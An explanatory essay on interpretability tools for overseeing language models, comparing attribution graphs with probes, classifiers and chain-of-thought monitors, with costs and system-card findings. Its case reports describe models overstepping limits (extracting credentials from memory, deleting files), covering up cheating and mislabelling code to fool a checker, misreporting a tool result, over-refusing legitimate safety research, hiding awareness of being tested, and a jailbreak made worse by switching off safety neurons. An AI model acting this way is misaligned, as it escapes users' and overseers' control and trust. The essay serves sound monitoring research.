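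Each graph also explains only one output token. For a 300-token answer, a researcher must choose the tokens that matter or read many graphs. The choice is obvious in the Dallas case, because one word completes the sentence, but finding the decisive token in a long session with a coding agent could be a large part of the work.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt took two hours, that would be eight hours per satisfying explanation, though researchers presumably abandon some prompts sooner. The estimate is rough, and the researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the rate on ordinary traffic could be quite different.

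Some failures affect the prompts that a safety team would want to understand. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written in scrambled letters and random capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had been trained on little text of this kind, and jailbreak writers often use unusual text on purpose.

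A graph can also miss a feature whose inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When the model gives a made-up fact about someone with a familiar name, part of the explanation is that these features are inactive. An ordinary graph contains only active features, so it leaves them out. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

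### Explaining attention

The original method has another large gap, which Anthropic has since partly closed. Because it fixes the attention patterns, it can trace information from one token to another but can't explain why the model attended to the first token. In one test, Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, correctly choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

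In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this step. Attention consists of many separate units called heads. Each head gives every pair of tokens a score, and a higher score means that the later token draws more on the earlier one. The score depends on the residual streams at both tokens, so the researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features:

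score = Σ Σ aᵢ × bⱼ × (uᵢᵀ · W · vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Feature i has activation aᵢ and direction uᵢ at the later token, feature j has activation bⱼ and direction vⱼ at the earlier token, and W belongs to the head. The researchers list the pairs by size and calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

For the question about the war, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. The researchers confirmed this by suppressing those features on B and adding them to the wrong options. They could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid part of the earlier computation.

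In another case, the researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads respond when the two concepts fit together and others when they clash. Making the "yellow" features less active and a "red" feature more active in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

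The additions make graphs more complete but no quicker to read. With 100 active features at each of two tokens, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs. The score for those two tokens also doesn't fully determine the attention pattern, because the attention one token receives depends on the other tokens' scores too. A researcher still has to look for the effects that kept the model from attending elsewhere.

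The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues replaced the original method's transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break down the residual stream itself into features at every layer. Every edge then spans only one layer, but effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the exact prompt under study.

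### Open tools and new transcoders

The method had no public software until May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, and a website run by Neuronpedia where people can make graphs without writing code. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

The library needs a graphics processor with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. It keeps the transcoder's decoders on disk until they are needed, so it requires about as much memory as the model alone. A user can therefore trace Gemma 2 2B on a free cloud machine.

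By November 2025, Hanna and colleagues had trained per-layer transcoders, which imitate each MLP separately, for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open work had stopped at models with 2 billion. Cross-layer transcoders were available only for Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, because they are harder to train.

Because of this progress, a researcher with a supported model no longer has to train a transcoder or write the software that computes the graph. Neuronpedia also offers feature descriptions written by a language model, but Hanna and colleagues still described labelling and grouping features as "highly manual processes". They also noted that nobody had found a way to combine graphs of single prompts into an account of how a model performs a whole task.

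### Does the transcoder take the same steps?

A transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs, but it might compute them by different steps from the original model. The graph would then show the transcoder's steps rather than the model's. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the steps match, and say they can't guarantee it.

Training particularly rewards cross-layer transcoders for skipping steps, because one feature can write to many layers. Suppose layer 1 of a toy network converts "Dallas" into "Texas" and layer 2 converts "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful transcoder has a "Dallas" feature that writes "Texas" and a "Texas" feature that writes "Austin". But a single "Dallas" feature could write "Texas" at layer 1 and "Austin" at layer 2. Both versions reproduce the network's outputs exactly, but the penalty for active features favors the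 second because it uses one feature instead of two.

The penalty is lower for the shortcut. If each decoder vector has length 1 and every active feature has activation 1, the two faithful features have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(c). The shortcut feature has two decoder vectors, which have length √2 when concatenated, so its penalty is tanh(√2 × c). That is about 30% lower for small c and 50% lower for large c. The resulting graph would connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin", as though the model had memorised the answer.

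Such shortcuts are harder to learn from real text. "Dallas" should lead to "Austin" only when the prompt asks for a capital, so the transcoder would need a separate feature for each combination of city and request. The toy example shows that the loss can favor a wrong account of the model's computation, but not how often this happens in practice.

Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of an unfaithful graph in the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". In a graph made with per-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforced each other. The graph made with cross-layer transcoders left out this reinforcement, so it is unfaithful if the reinforcement also happens in the original model.

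The researchers also tested the replacement more broadly by making the same small change inside the original model and the corrected replacement, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the sizes of the effects. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better but did slightly worse on this test, so adding features may not solve the problem.

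There are several replies to the objection. The transcoder has to match the output of every layer's MLP, not just the final answer, which rules out many alternative computations, though not the shortcut above. In a test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph was a fairly good guide to what happened when the researchers switched off the first feature in the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). Cross-layer graphs also remove clutter, such as a chain of near-identical Copenhagen features in successive layers.

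Using per-layer transcoders would not avoid the objection. In the toy network, the residual stream still carries "Dallas" when layer 2 reads it, so a per-layer feature could also map "Dallas" directly to "Austin". In Anthropic's tests, the directions of the effects were about as faithful for per-layer transcoders as for cross-layer ones.

The Dallas case is among the better supported because the decisive experiment, replacing Texas with California, was done in the original model and changed the answer as predicted. That result holds whatever other flaws the transcoder has. The absence of a step from the graph is much weaker evidence about the model. If the graph had contained no "Texas" features, the model might have memorised the answer, or the transcoder might have skipped a step that the model takes.

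### Why a graph doesn't give a verdict

A probe outputs one number, for which a company can choose a threshold. An attribution graph has hundreds of nodes and thousands of edges, and what they mean depends on the question being asked. A strong path from a "harmful request" feature might be worrying if the model complied and reassuring if it refused. A person has to form an explanation from the graph and then design an experiment that could disprove it.

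Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss the computation that matters for safety, so they think finding nothing suspicious should lower the estimated danger only very modestly. This limits how much weight a company can give to graphs in an audit before a release, where the aim is often to rule problems out.

A company could in principle have experts classify each graph as harmful or harmless, but it would then have to measure how often they were wrong. By the calculation used earlier for probes, they would have to classify 2,995 harmless cases without a false alarm to support a false positive rate of 0.1%. At one to two hours per graph, this would take one person one and a half to three years of full-time work. The result would apply only to that model and that way of reading the graphs.

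A graph can still lead to a check that runs on every request. Lindsey and colleagues point out that once researchers have a hypothesis about how a model works, they may be able to test it with simpler tools such as linear probes. If graphs of a few prompts suggest that a certain internal state precedes harmful answers, a company can train a probe to detect that state and measure the probe's error rates on labelled traffic.

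## What offline inspection has found before model releases

Anthropic used attribution graphs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 for release. The model's *System Card* (2026), published with it in February, describes several investigations that used these graphs or two quicker tools for looking inside the model. Most of them began after someone had noticed odd behaviour, so the researchers were looking for the cause of a known problem, whereas a live monitor has to decide whether there is a problem.

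### Features and activation oracles

One of the quicker tools is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the residual stream into features, much as a transcoder does for the MLPs. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained one on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers can run it on a transcript, the record of one conversation or task, and see which features are active on each token. They can learn from this which concepts the model represents, but not how those concepts led to the output.

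The other tool is the activation oracle, a language model that describes an activation in words. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.6 as its oracle, to take a single activation and write 256 tokens about its meaning. In one example, the model reads the first line of a rhyme, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. Given the activation at the end of that line, the oracle describes a children's verse that is probably about a rabbit.

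An oracle's description is much easier to read than a graph, but it may be wrong. Anthropic later renamed the tool "activation verbalizer" and warned that it can invent details. The researchers treat a concept as solid evidence if it appears consistently in the descriptions, especially across several tokens.

### Two graphs of Claude Opus 4.6

In automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported tool results. In one episode, a faulty tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model was trying to mislead the user.

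Anthropic's attribution graph for this episode showed two competing routes to the answer. One led from the tool's result and promoted 492. The stronger route led from the user's description of the program, where the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Anthropic concluded that the model had repeated its earlier answer and had not set out to deceive anyone. But deception features were also active on the tokens after "491", so the model seems to have represented its claim as misleading once it had made it.

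A monitor could have detected the mismatch by comparing the two numbers, but the comparison wouldn't have shown the cause. The graph shows a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the explanation in the Dallas example. Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the earlier calculation to see whether the model would then answer 492.

The other graph concerned "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers during training. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 and then wrote 48. In the graph, the 48 traced back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. The oracle's output likewise described 48 as the standard answer to a classic problem.

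Anthropic reports no intervention here either, but it had independent evidence from the training data, which contained the wrong answer to this problem. Training had therefore rewarded the model for writing 48. Such a finding is useful because a company can then correct the data.

### Causes found without graphs

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room while they drank vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The oracle's output already included Russian at the word "next", before the user had mentioned vodka, and a feature for Russia became active at the same point. The researchers studied five such transcripts, each with a different language, and in all five the model represented that language long before writing in it.

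Anthropic also investigated why Claude models refused to help with legitimate AI safety research. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of such requests in Anthropic's test, compared with about 60% for the previous generation. In Anthropic's example, a user wanted to make test prompts look more like ordinary use. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's message, before the model began its answer, so the model probably refused because it misclassified the request as harmful.

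The model's stated reason was that the work would undermine safety tests. This made so little sense that the researchers suspected a cover story. They found no additional deception features where the model gave this reason, but that is only weak evidence that the model was being honest, since the autoencoder may lack the relevant feature.

A third investigation found knowledge that the model no longer expressed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published experiment on AI deception. The final version no longer did so on the prompt that Anthropic tested. But when the researchers applied the oracle to that prompt and a normal answer, the oracle's output still mentioned the company, although a monitor reading the answer would have seen no sign of it.

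In none of these three cases does Anthropic report changing the features to see whether the behaviour changed. The samples also say little about how common each cause is. Suppose the five language switches were a random sample, and let p be the share of all switches in which the model represents the language early. The chance that all five would show it is p⁵. The lowest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

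p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 55%

Five matching cases therefore support only the claim that the explanation holds for at least 55% of switches. For a single transcript, such as the one with the faulty tool, the same calculation gives a minimum of 5%. Researchers also choose these transcripts because they look interesting, so a company needs another method to measure how often a problem occurs in use.

### Risky actions by Claude Mythos Preview

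Anthropic tested causes more directly in its next major investigation, of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In one session with an Anthropic employee, the model had to fix a bug and submit a digitally signed change, but it lacked the signing credentials. When the employee insisted that the model had done this before, it searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

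A feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched for credentials. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model worked on the task by ordinary means and didn't look for credentials. When they amplified it strongly, the model also searched less often, because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. A monitor based on this feature could therefore raise an alarm just as the model is about to refuse.

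The researchers also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. They cut off real transcripts just before the action and had the model continue them while they added different vectors to its activations. Vectors for calm emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia or caution had the opposite effect. Unlike the two graphs of Opus 4.6, these experiments support a causal claim about a group of cases.

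Features were less useful for explaining why training had made some of this behaviour more common. The researchers had trouble linking these increases to particular features, but in some cases a simple text search of the training data found examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

In rare cases, an early version also covered up what it had done. In one of the two transcripts Anthropic examined, the model was not supposed to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. The researchers found no concerning features during the search, which suggests the breach was accidental, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer with a widened margin of error so that it would not look suspicious. It wrote down this reasoning, so a chain-of-thought monitor could have caught the cover-up. The features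 mainly helped show when the accident turned into cheating.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Tests before a release are less informative if a model can recognise them and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when asked to pick out the test from a pair of conversations, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. A monitor that counted only these mentions would have ranked Opus 4.6 as the least aware of the three.

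Anthropic calls awareness "unverbalized" when the activations suggest that the model regards the situation as a test but its text doesn't mention one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, also describes a search for unspoken reasoning about a grader, the program or model that scores answers during training. The table shows the rates that Anthropic reports for three models. The rates come from different methods and kinds of text, so they do not show a trend.

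| Model | Text examined | What Anthropic counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Reinforcement learning transcripts | Relevant activity in one group of test-awareness features, usually with awareness in the text too | About 0.1% |
| Mythos Preview | Model turns in simulated safety tests | Awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | Model turns in employees' coding sessions | Unspoken awareness of being tested | About 0.3% |
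| Opus 4.8 | Reinforcement learning episodes | Unspoken reasoning about a grader that the prompt didn't mention | About 5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Reinforcement learning episodes | Signs of trying to game the grader, whether or not the prompt mentioned grading | 0.5% |

For Mythos Preview, the researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. They found no awareness of being tested in 83.0% of turns, and 9.4% were ambiguous. In 71.3% of conversations, no turn showed unspoken awareness, while the rest had it in at least one turn.

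Only 7 of about 2,700 turns in the coding sessions showed awareness of being tested, so random errors probably don't explain most of the much higher rate in the tests. But the tests were more dramatic than ordinary coding, and Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real high-stakes conversations. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

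The 5% for Opus 4.8 is less certain. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes, decoded the activations of 50 random tokens in each into descriptions, and had a Claude model judge them. False readings add up over 50 tokens. If one positive description is enough to count an episode and the errors are independent, 4.9% of episodes would be counted wrongly even if only 0.1% of tokens gave a false reading.

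Anthropic has some evidence that the descriptions aren't simply made up. It does not trust the method to give a precise rate, and it thinks the true rate could be higher than 5% because it examined so few tokens. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the related concern that the evaluators' agreement may reflect shared assumptions, since they come largely from the same family of models.

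Some individual cases are more convincing than the rates. In one task, Mythos Preview used macros despite instructions not to, and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead a program that might check the work. The model's text contained no such reasoning, although a monitor that read the code could have noticed the false label.

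Anthropic suppressed a model's awareness of being tested to find out whether that awareness affects behaviour. The researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts, one of which described a test, and subtracted the difference between them from the model's activations during its safety tests. For Opus 4.6, subtracting one of the four versions of this difference moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. Misbehaviour stayed close to zero in separate tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

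The increase may occur because the model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real, or because suspecting a test is part of how it recognises a malicious request. In the second case, the same suspicion would protect real users too. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this shouldn't be very difficult to test.

Suppressing test awareness also increased misbehaviour in Mythos Preview, though the model still behaved better than an unaltered Opus 4.6. Misbehaviour, including deception, rose in Opus 4.8 too, but that result is harder to interpret because misbehaviour also rose somewhat when the researchers subtracted vectors unrelated to testing. The interventions also made the model's answers worse in general, which could account for some of the increase.

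### From an offline finding to a probe

Once researchers have identified a useful feature, they can look for it in any number of transcripts. A sparse autoencoder usually calculates each feature's value the way a linear probe scores a token, except that it sets low values to zero. Software can therefore track one feature without running the rest of the autoencoder.

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a large-scale automatic check that used signals from offline inspection. It began with features for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception and cheating on tasks, then added features that researchers had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

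The system regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest value in each one. It flagged a transcript if any of these values would fall in the top 1% of a comparison set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as a character in a story telling lies. People then read the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for the criteria it would be scored on.

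If such a system tracked a hypothetical 20 independent features, each flagging 1% of transcripts similar to the comparison set, it would flag 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of them. That is acceptable when a second model filters a sample and no user is waiting, but a company would need much stricter thresholds to block answers in live traffic. The features also miss some reasoning. In another transcript, the verbalizer found unspoken reasoning about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no feature for it and suspected that their autoencoder was too small.

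For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used distress-related features to find new cases of answer thrashing automatically. Researchers had first documented the behaviour in Opus 4.6 and found features for panic and frustration active during it. This is a less clear example of an offline finding becoming a probe, because Anthropic was already tracking distress in general.

Anthropic has also begun to automate these investigations. For Opus 4.8, it gave a Claude model tools for examining features and had that model look for conflicts between the activations and the stated reasoning in transcripts already flagged as concerning. In one case, a user asked about an image that wasn't there, and Opus 4.8 made up a description. Its reasoning never mentioned the missing image, but a "missing attachment" feature was active. If the automated investigator proves reliable, this work will depend much less on human experts.

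Anthropic does not list attribution graphs among its main tools for Mythos Preview, and they do not appear in its work on the internals of Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoder features, verbalizers, probes and interventions. The later work shows that offline inspection can produce monitors, but no documented monitor started from an attribution graph. Interpretability was still part of the assessment in June 2026, when Anthropic reported signs that Claude Mythos 5 was aware it was breaking rules during some reckless actions.

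### Effects on release decisions

Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than its predecessor in a few areas, but not enough to affect its deployment assessment. Anthropic's case that the model was safe to use rested partly on interpretability work. Its *Sabotage Risk Report*, published shortly after the launch, says that this work, simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals. The report rates the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible".

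The main restrictions and changes in risk ratings since then have had other causes. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity abilities, according to *Overview*, an outside summary of that model's card. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In September, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents in its models' cybersecurity tests.

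The interpretability work has had its clearest practical effect on training. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found by monitoring features. It never used the features directly to reward or penalise a model. Doing so could have taught the model to misbehave without activating them.

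## The cost of each method on one workload

Anthropic's researchers could spend hours on a transcript because they studied only a few. To see how checking all of a company's traffic differs, suppose that a company serves 1 million requests a day with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Each request has 1,000 tokens, counting the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.

The model has 27 billion parameters, so it performs about 54 billion operations per token, or 5.4 × 10¹⁹ a day. An H100 performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for attribution graphs, would take 30 hours to perform one day's operations. Real serving takes longer, because generating tokens one at a time uses the hardware less efficiently. The percentages below compare numbers of operations, so they are only a rough guide to cost.

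### Probes, classifiers and monitors

The operation counts given earlier for an all-layer probe and a 4-billion-parameter classifier, about 377,000 and 8 billion per token, come from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which uses this same model as its example. Their ratio is about 21,000. But the paper assumes 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, whereas the published configuration of Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers. (Its predecessor, Gemma 2 27B, has 46 layers.) The corrected figure for the probe is

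2 × 62 × 5,376 ≈ 667,000 operations per token

This correction nearly doubles the probe's compute and lowers the ratio to about 12,000, but the probe still adds only about 0.0012% to the model's own operations. Running it on all 1 million requests would take an H100 about 1.3 seconds a day.

The operation count doesn't include storage, which matters if the company wants to keep the activations, for example to train a better probe. At two bytes per number, the activations of all layers take up about 667 kilobytes per token, or about 667 terabytes for a day's traffic.

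Running the 4-billion-parameter classifier on every request adds about 15% to compute. The classifier need not add much delay if it checks the answer in batches of tokens while the model is still generating it, as the classifiers for Claude do.

For a cascade of the two that escalates 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's does, the average cost is

0.67 million + 0.055 × 8 billion ≈ 441 million operations per token

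That is about 0.8% of the model's own compute, assuming escalated requests are average in length. If the probe escalated only 1% of requests, the cascade would add 0.15%.

A chain-of-thought monitor as large as the served model needs another 54 billion operations for every token it reads. This doubles the compute, in line with the estimate by Kramár and colleagues. If the monitor writes 200 tokens before its verdict, the added compute rises from 100% to 120% of the served model's. Writing those tokens takes four seconds at an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second.

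### A graph for every request

The company could build attribution graphs for this model without training a transcoder. The documentation for Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library now lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These models need an experimental version of the software that is slower and uses more memory.

By default, the library traces at most 7,500 features per graph, with one backward pass for each. If a pass takes as much compute as reading the request, one graph takes about 7,500 times that much. A single H100 would need 13.5 minutes per graph, and graphing every request would take about 9,400 H100s running all day. The library processes 256 features at a time, which makes better use of the chip but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

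Even this would leave most of the computation untraced. If each token has 100 active features, as assumed earlier, a 1,000-token request has 100,000 active features, and the default limit covers fewer than a tenth of them.

Someone then has to read the graphs. Anthropic reports that reading a graph takes up to two hours. At two hours each, 1 million graphs a day would take 250,000 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. At ten minutes each, they would still take about 21,000 people. A team of ten could keep up only if each graph took no more than 0.29 seconds. These figures assume one graph per request, and each graph explains a single token of the answer.

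| Check on all 1 million requests | H100 time per day | Compute added to serving | Delay | Human time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-layer probe | 1.3 seconds | 0.0012% | Almost none | Flags only |
| Cascade, 5.5% escalated | 15 minutes | 0.8% | Almost none for most requests | Flags only |
| Classifier with 4 billion parameters | 4.4 hours | 15% | Short | Flags only |
| Chain-of-thought monitor as large as the model, writing 200 tokens | 36 hours | 120% | About 4 seconds | Flags only |
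| Attribution graph and analyst | 225,000 hours | 7,500 times serving | More than 2 hours | 2 million hours |

Human review time depends on the false positive rate and on whether people review flags at all. At five minutes per flag, the figure used earlier, each 0.1% of requests flagged adds about 83 hours of review a day.

The first premise was that chain-of-thought monitors are cheap enough to run on every request and circuit graphs are not. On this workload, graphs are far too expensive to run on every request, in both compute and labour. The claim about monitors needs a qualification, because a company can run a full-sized monitor on every request, but this costs more than serving the model. Such a monitor uses at least 81,000 times as much compute as the probe, whereas a graph uses only about 7,500 times as much as a monitor.

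If the served model were ten times as large, the separate classifier would add only 1.5% to the compute, while a monitor as large as the model would still double it. Longer requests would leave most of the percentages unchanged, but the company would have to either trace more features for each graph or leave more of them out.

### What a sample can find

A company could instead have analysts read graphs of a small sample. Suppose that a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 requests, which is about 100 times a day on this workload. The chance that 100 randomly chosen requests include at least one case is

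1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 1%

Reading those 100 graphs would take 25 people a day. For a 95% chance of including a case, the sample would need about 30,000 graphs, which would take about 60,000 hours to read. The analyst also has to understand the case. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, the chance that 100 random graphs would yield a useful explanation of a case is about 0.25%.

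Random samples work much better for common behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in one request out of 20, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one case. But if the sample contains none, the company can be 95% confident only that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 3% of requests, which on this workload could still be almost 30,000 a day.

An audit is more likely to find real cases if analysts draw the sample from requests that another check has flagged. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of the day's 100 cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests. It flags about 1,090 requests in total, so a random 100 of them would contain about eight real cases. However, analysts never see the ten cases the classifier missed, and these may be the ones that most need explaining.

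### Language models that label graphs

Labelling and grouping features takes most of the human time, so researchers have tried using a language model to do it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to label graphs of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges or drops groups that add nothing.

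The researchers compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 93% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human-made ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Using only the top 50 features, which made the automatic groups closer in size to the human-made ones, lowered their score to 81%. In a second test, which used passages of text instead of features, the two kinds of groups scored about the same.

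They also tried 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, each with a state or country as the unstated intermediate step. The automatic labels included that step in 97 cases. In two others the relevant features were in the graph but the language model left them ungrouped, and in one the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing the groups that the language model found made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the groups played a causal role in the answer. The task was easier because every prompt followed the same template and the researchers knew what to look for.

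Addition was harder. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and the other for the rough size of the sum. On about 200 addition prompts, Patel and colleagues obtained 1,885 groups, but only 12 had a label that named any arithmetic mechanism. Most of the other labels named digits in the question or were vague, such as "year digits". The groups still scored 87% on the test of picking the right feature, so a high score shows that the features in a group belong together, but not that the labels explain how the model reached its answer.

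One reason may be the language model's limited input. It receives the descriptions of the graph's features but not their layers, their positions in the prompt or the connections between them, all of which a human analyst relies on.

Labelling costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with around 585. Labelling one graph for each request in the invented workload would cost $50,000 to $600,000 a day, not counting the cost of computing the graphs. Labelling a smaller graph uses about 47,000 tokens, including those the language model writes, and labelling a larger one uses about 942,000. The company would process at least 47 tokens of labelling for every token of traffic. Storing feature descriptions and reusing them across prompts could reduce this, although the researchers generate new ones for each prompt.

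Automatic labels are more useful for searching through many graphs. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was. They then read the ten most promising and found two interesting. In one of the two, a highway "begins to follow the North" and the model continues with "Fork". River features were active although the passage never mentioned water, and when the model kept writing, it named the North Fork of the Flathead River. Labelling all 1,000 graphs would cost around $50, at about $0.05 each, while reading them would take people up to 2,000 hours. But the researchers didn't read the 990 rejected graphs, so they don't know how many interesting ones they missed.

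### Grouping by what neurons do

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated more of the process and avoided transcoders. They trace the model's own neurons, so the company would not have to train extra components. For each neuron, the software calculates how much each token of the prompt contributes to its activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. Two neurons go in the same group if they are similar in both respects. With similarities a and b, the combined similarity on one prompt is the harmonic mean:

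2ab / (a + b)

If two neurons respond to the same words (a = 0.9) but promote mostly different answers (b = 0.1), their combined score is 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. The low score keeps neurons with different effects in separate groups. Language models then write a description of each group, and the software scores each description by how well another model can predict the group's behaviour from it.

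The researchers compared the language model's descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups from the Dallas example. For the words that activate a group, the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For the group's effect on the output, it was 0.81 for the language model and 0.65 for the expert. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because the software kept the best of 20 descriptions for each group.

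Arora and colleagues also studied a jailbreak, which is closer to what a safety team would need. In the prompt, a user in a hurry complains about "ridiculous" advice, says five pills are left over and asks which to take. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes recommends taking all five. The software grouped neurons across more than 150 variants of this prompt, and the researchers changed each group's activity while the model answered the original prompt. Without changes, 28% of answers were harmful. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%.

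Some labels would have misled a reader. One group was labelled "medication safety deflection", which suggests that it prevents harmful advice, but switching it off reduced harmful answers to zero and doubling it raised them to 38%. The researchers found this by experiment, which requires more model runs for each graph. A person also has to choose the number of groups, 20 in this case and 64 for the capitals. The method used many variants of a prompt already known to be harmful, whereas a live check would have only the new request to work from.

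### A verdict from the shape of a graph

Someone still has to decide from the descriptions whether anything is wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, automated that decision too. They built a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning and reduced it to statistics, such as the number of active features in each layer and how densely they were connected. A classifier then used these statistics to predict whether the step was correct, so nobody had to label the features.

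The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92 on arithmetic, 0.76 on true-or-false logic and 0.70 on school maths problems. On all three, it beat every other method tested, including simple probes, which scored at most 0.56. Graphs evidently contain information about reasoning errors that those probes did not detect.

The classifier's false alarms would still rule it out for live traffic. At a threshold that caught 95% of errors, it wrongly flagged 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in each of the other two tasks. With one step checked per request, the invented workload would produce about 370,000 false alarms a day even at the 37% rate. The patterns that indicated errors also differed between tasks, so a company would probably need labelled examples for each kind of work. The classifier detected mistakes in calculation, which are easier to label than deception or misuse. Zhao and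 colleagues describe the method as too computationally intensive to use as a practical verifier.

Automation mainly helps with human labour, one of the five conditions for running a check on every request. Ready-made transcoders and methods that use neurons directly have also made the signal easier to access, though unusual text can still produce a graph full of error nodes. Compute remains thousands of times too high, even without counting labelling. The delay rules out an inline check, but an asynchronous one could still work if the company had enough chips. The false positive rate is far too high in the one case where researchers have measured it.

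A company could easily afford these costs for an offline audit of a small sample. Computing 100 graphs a day would take about 22 hours on one H100. Labelling them would cost between $5 and $60 at the prices above, whereas an analyst would need 200 hours to do it.

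## What the large labs deploy and what they research

A company can run monitors on all its traffic and still have a few researchers study circuits, because reading a small sample of graphs takes few resources compared with serving a large product. The second premise, that labs with large products favour monitors over circuit analysis, could therefore be true of their deployments but not of their research.

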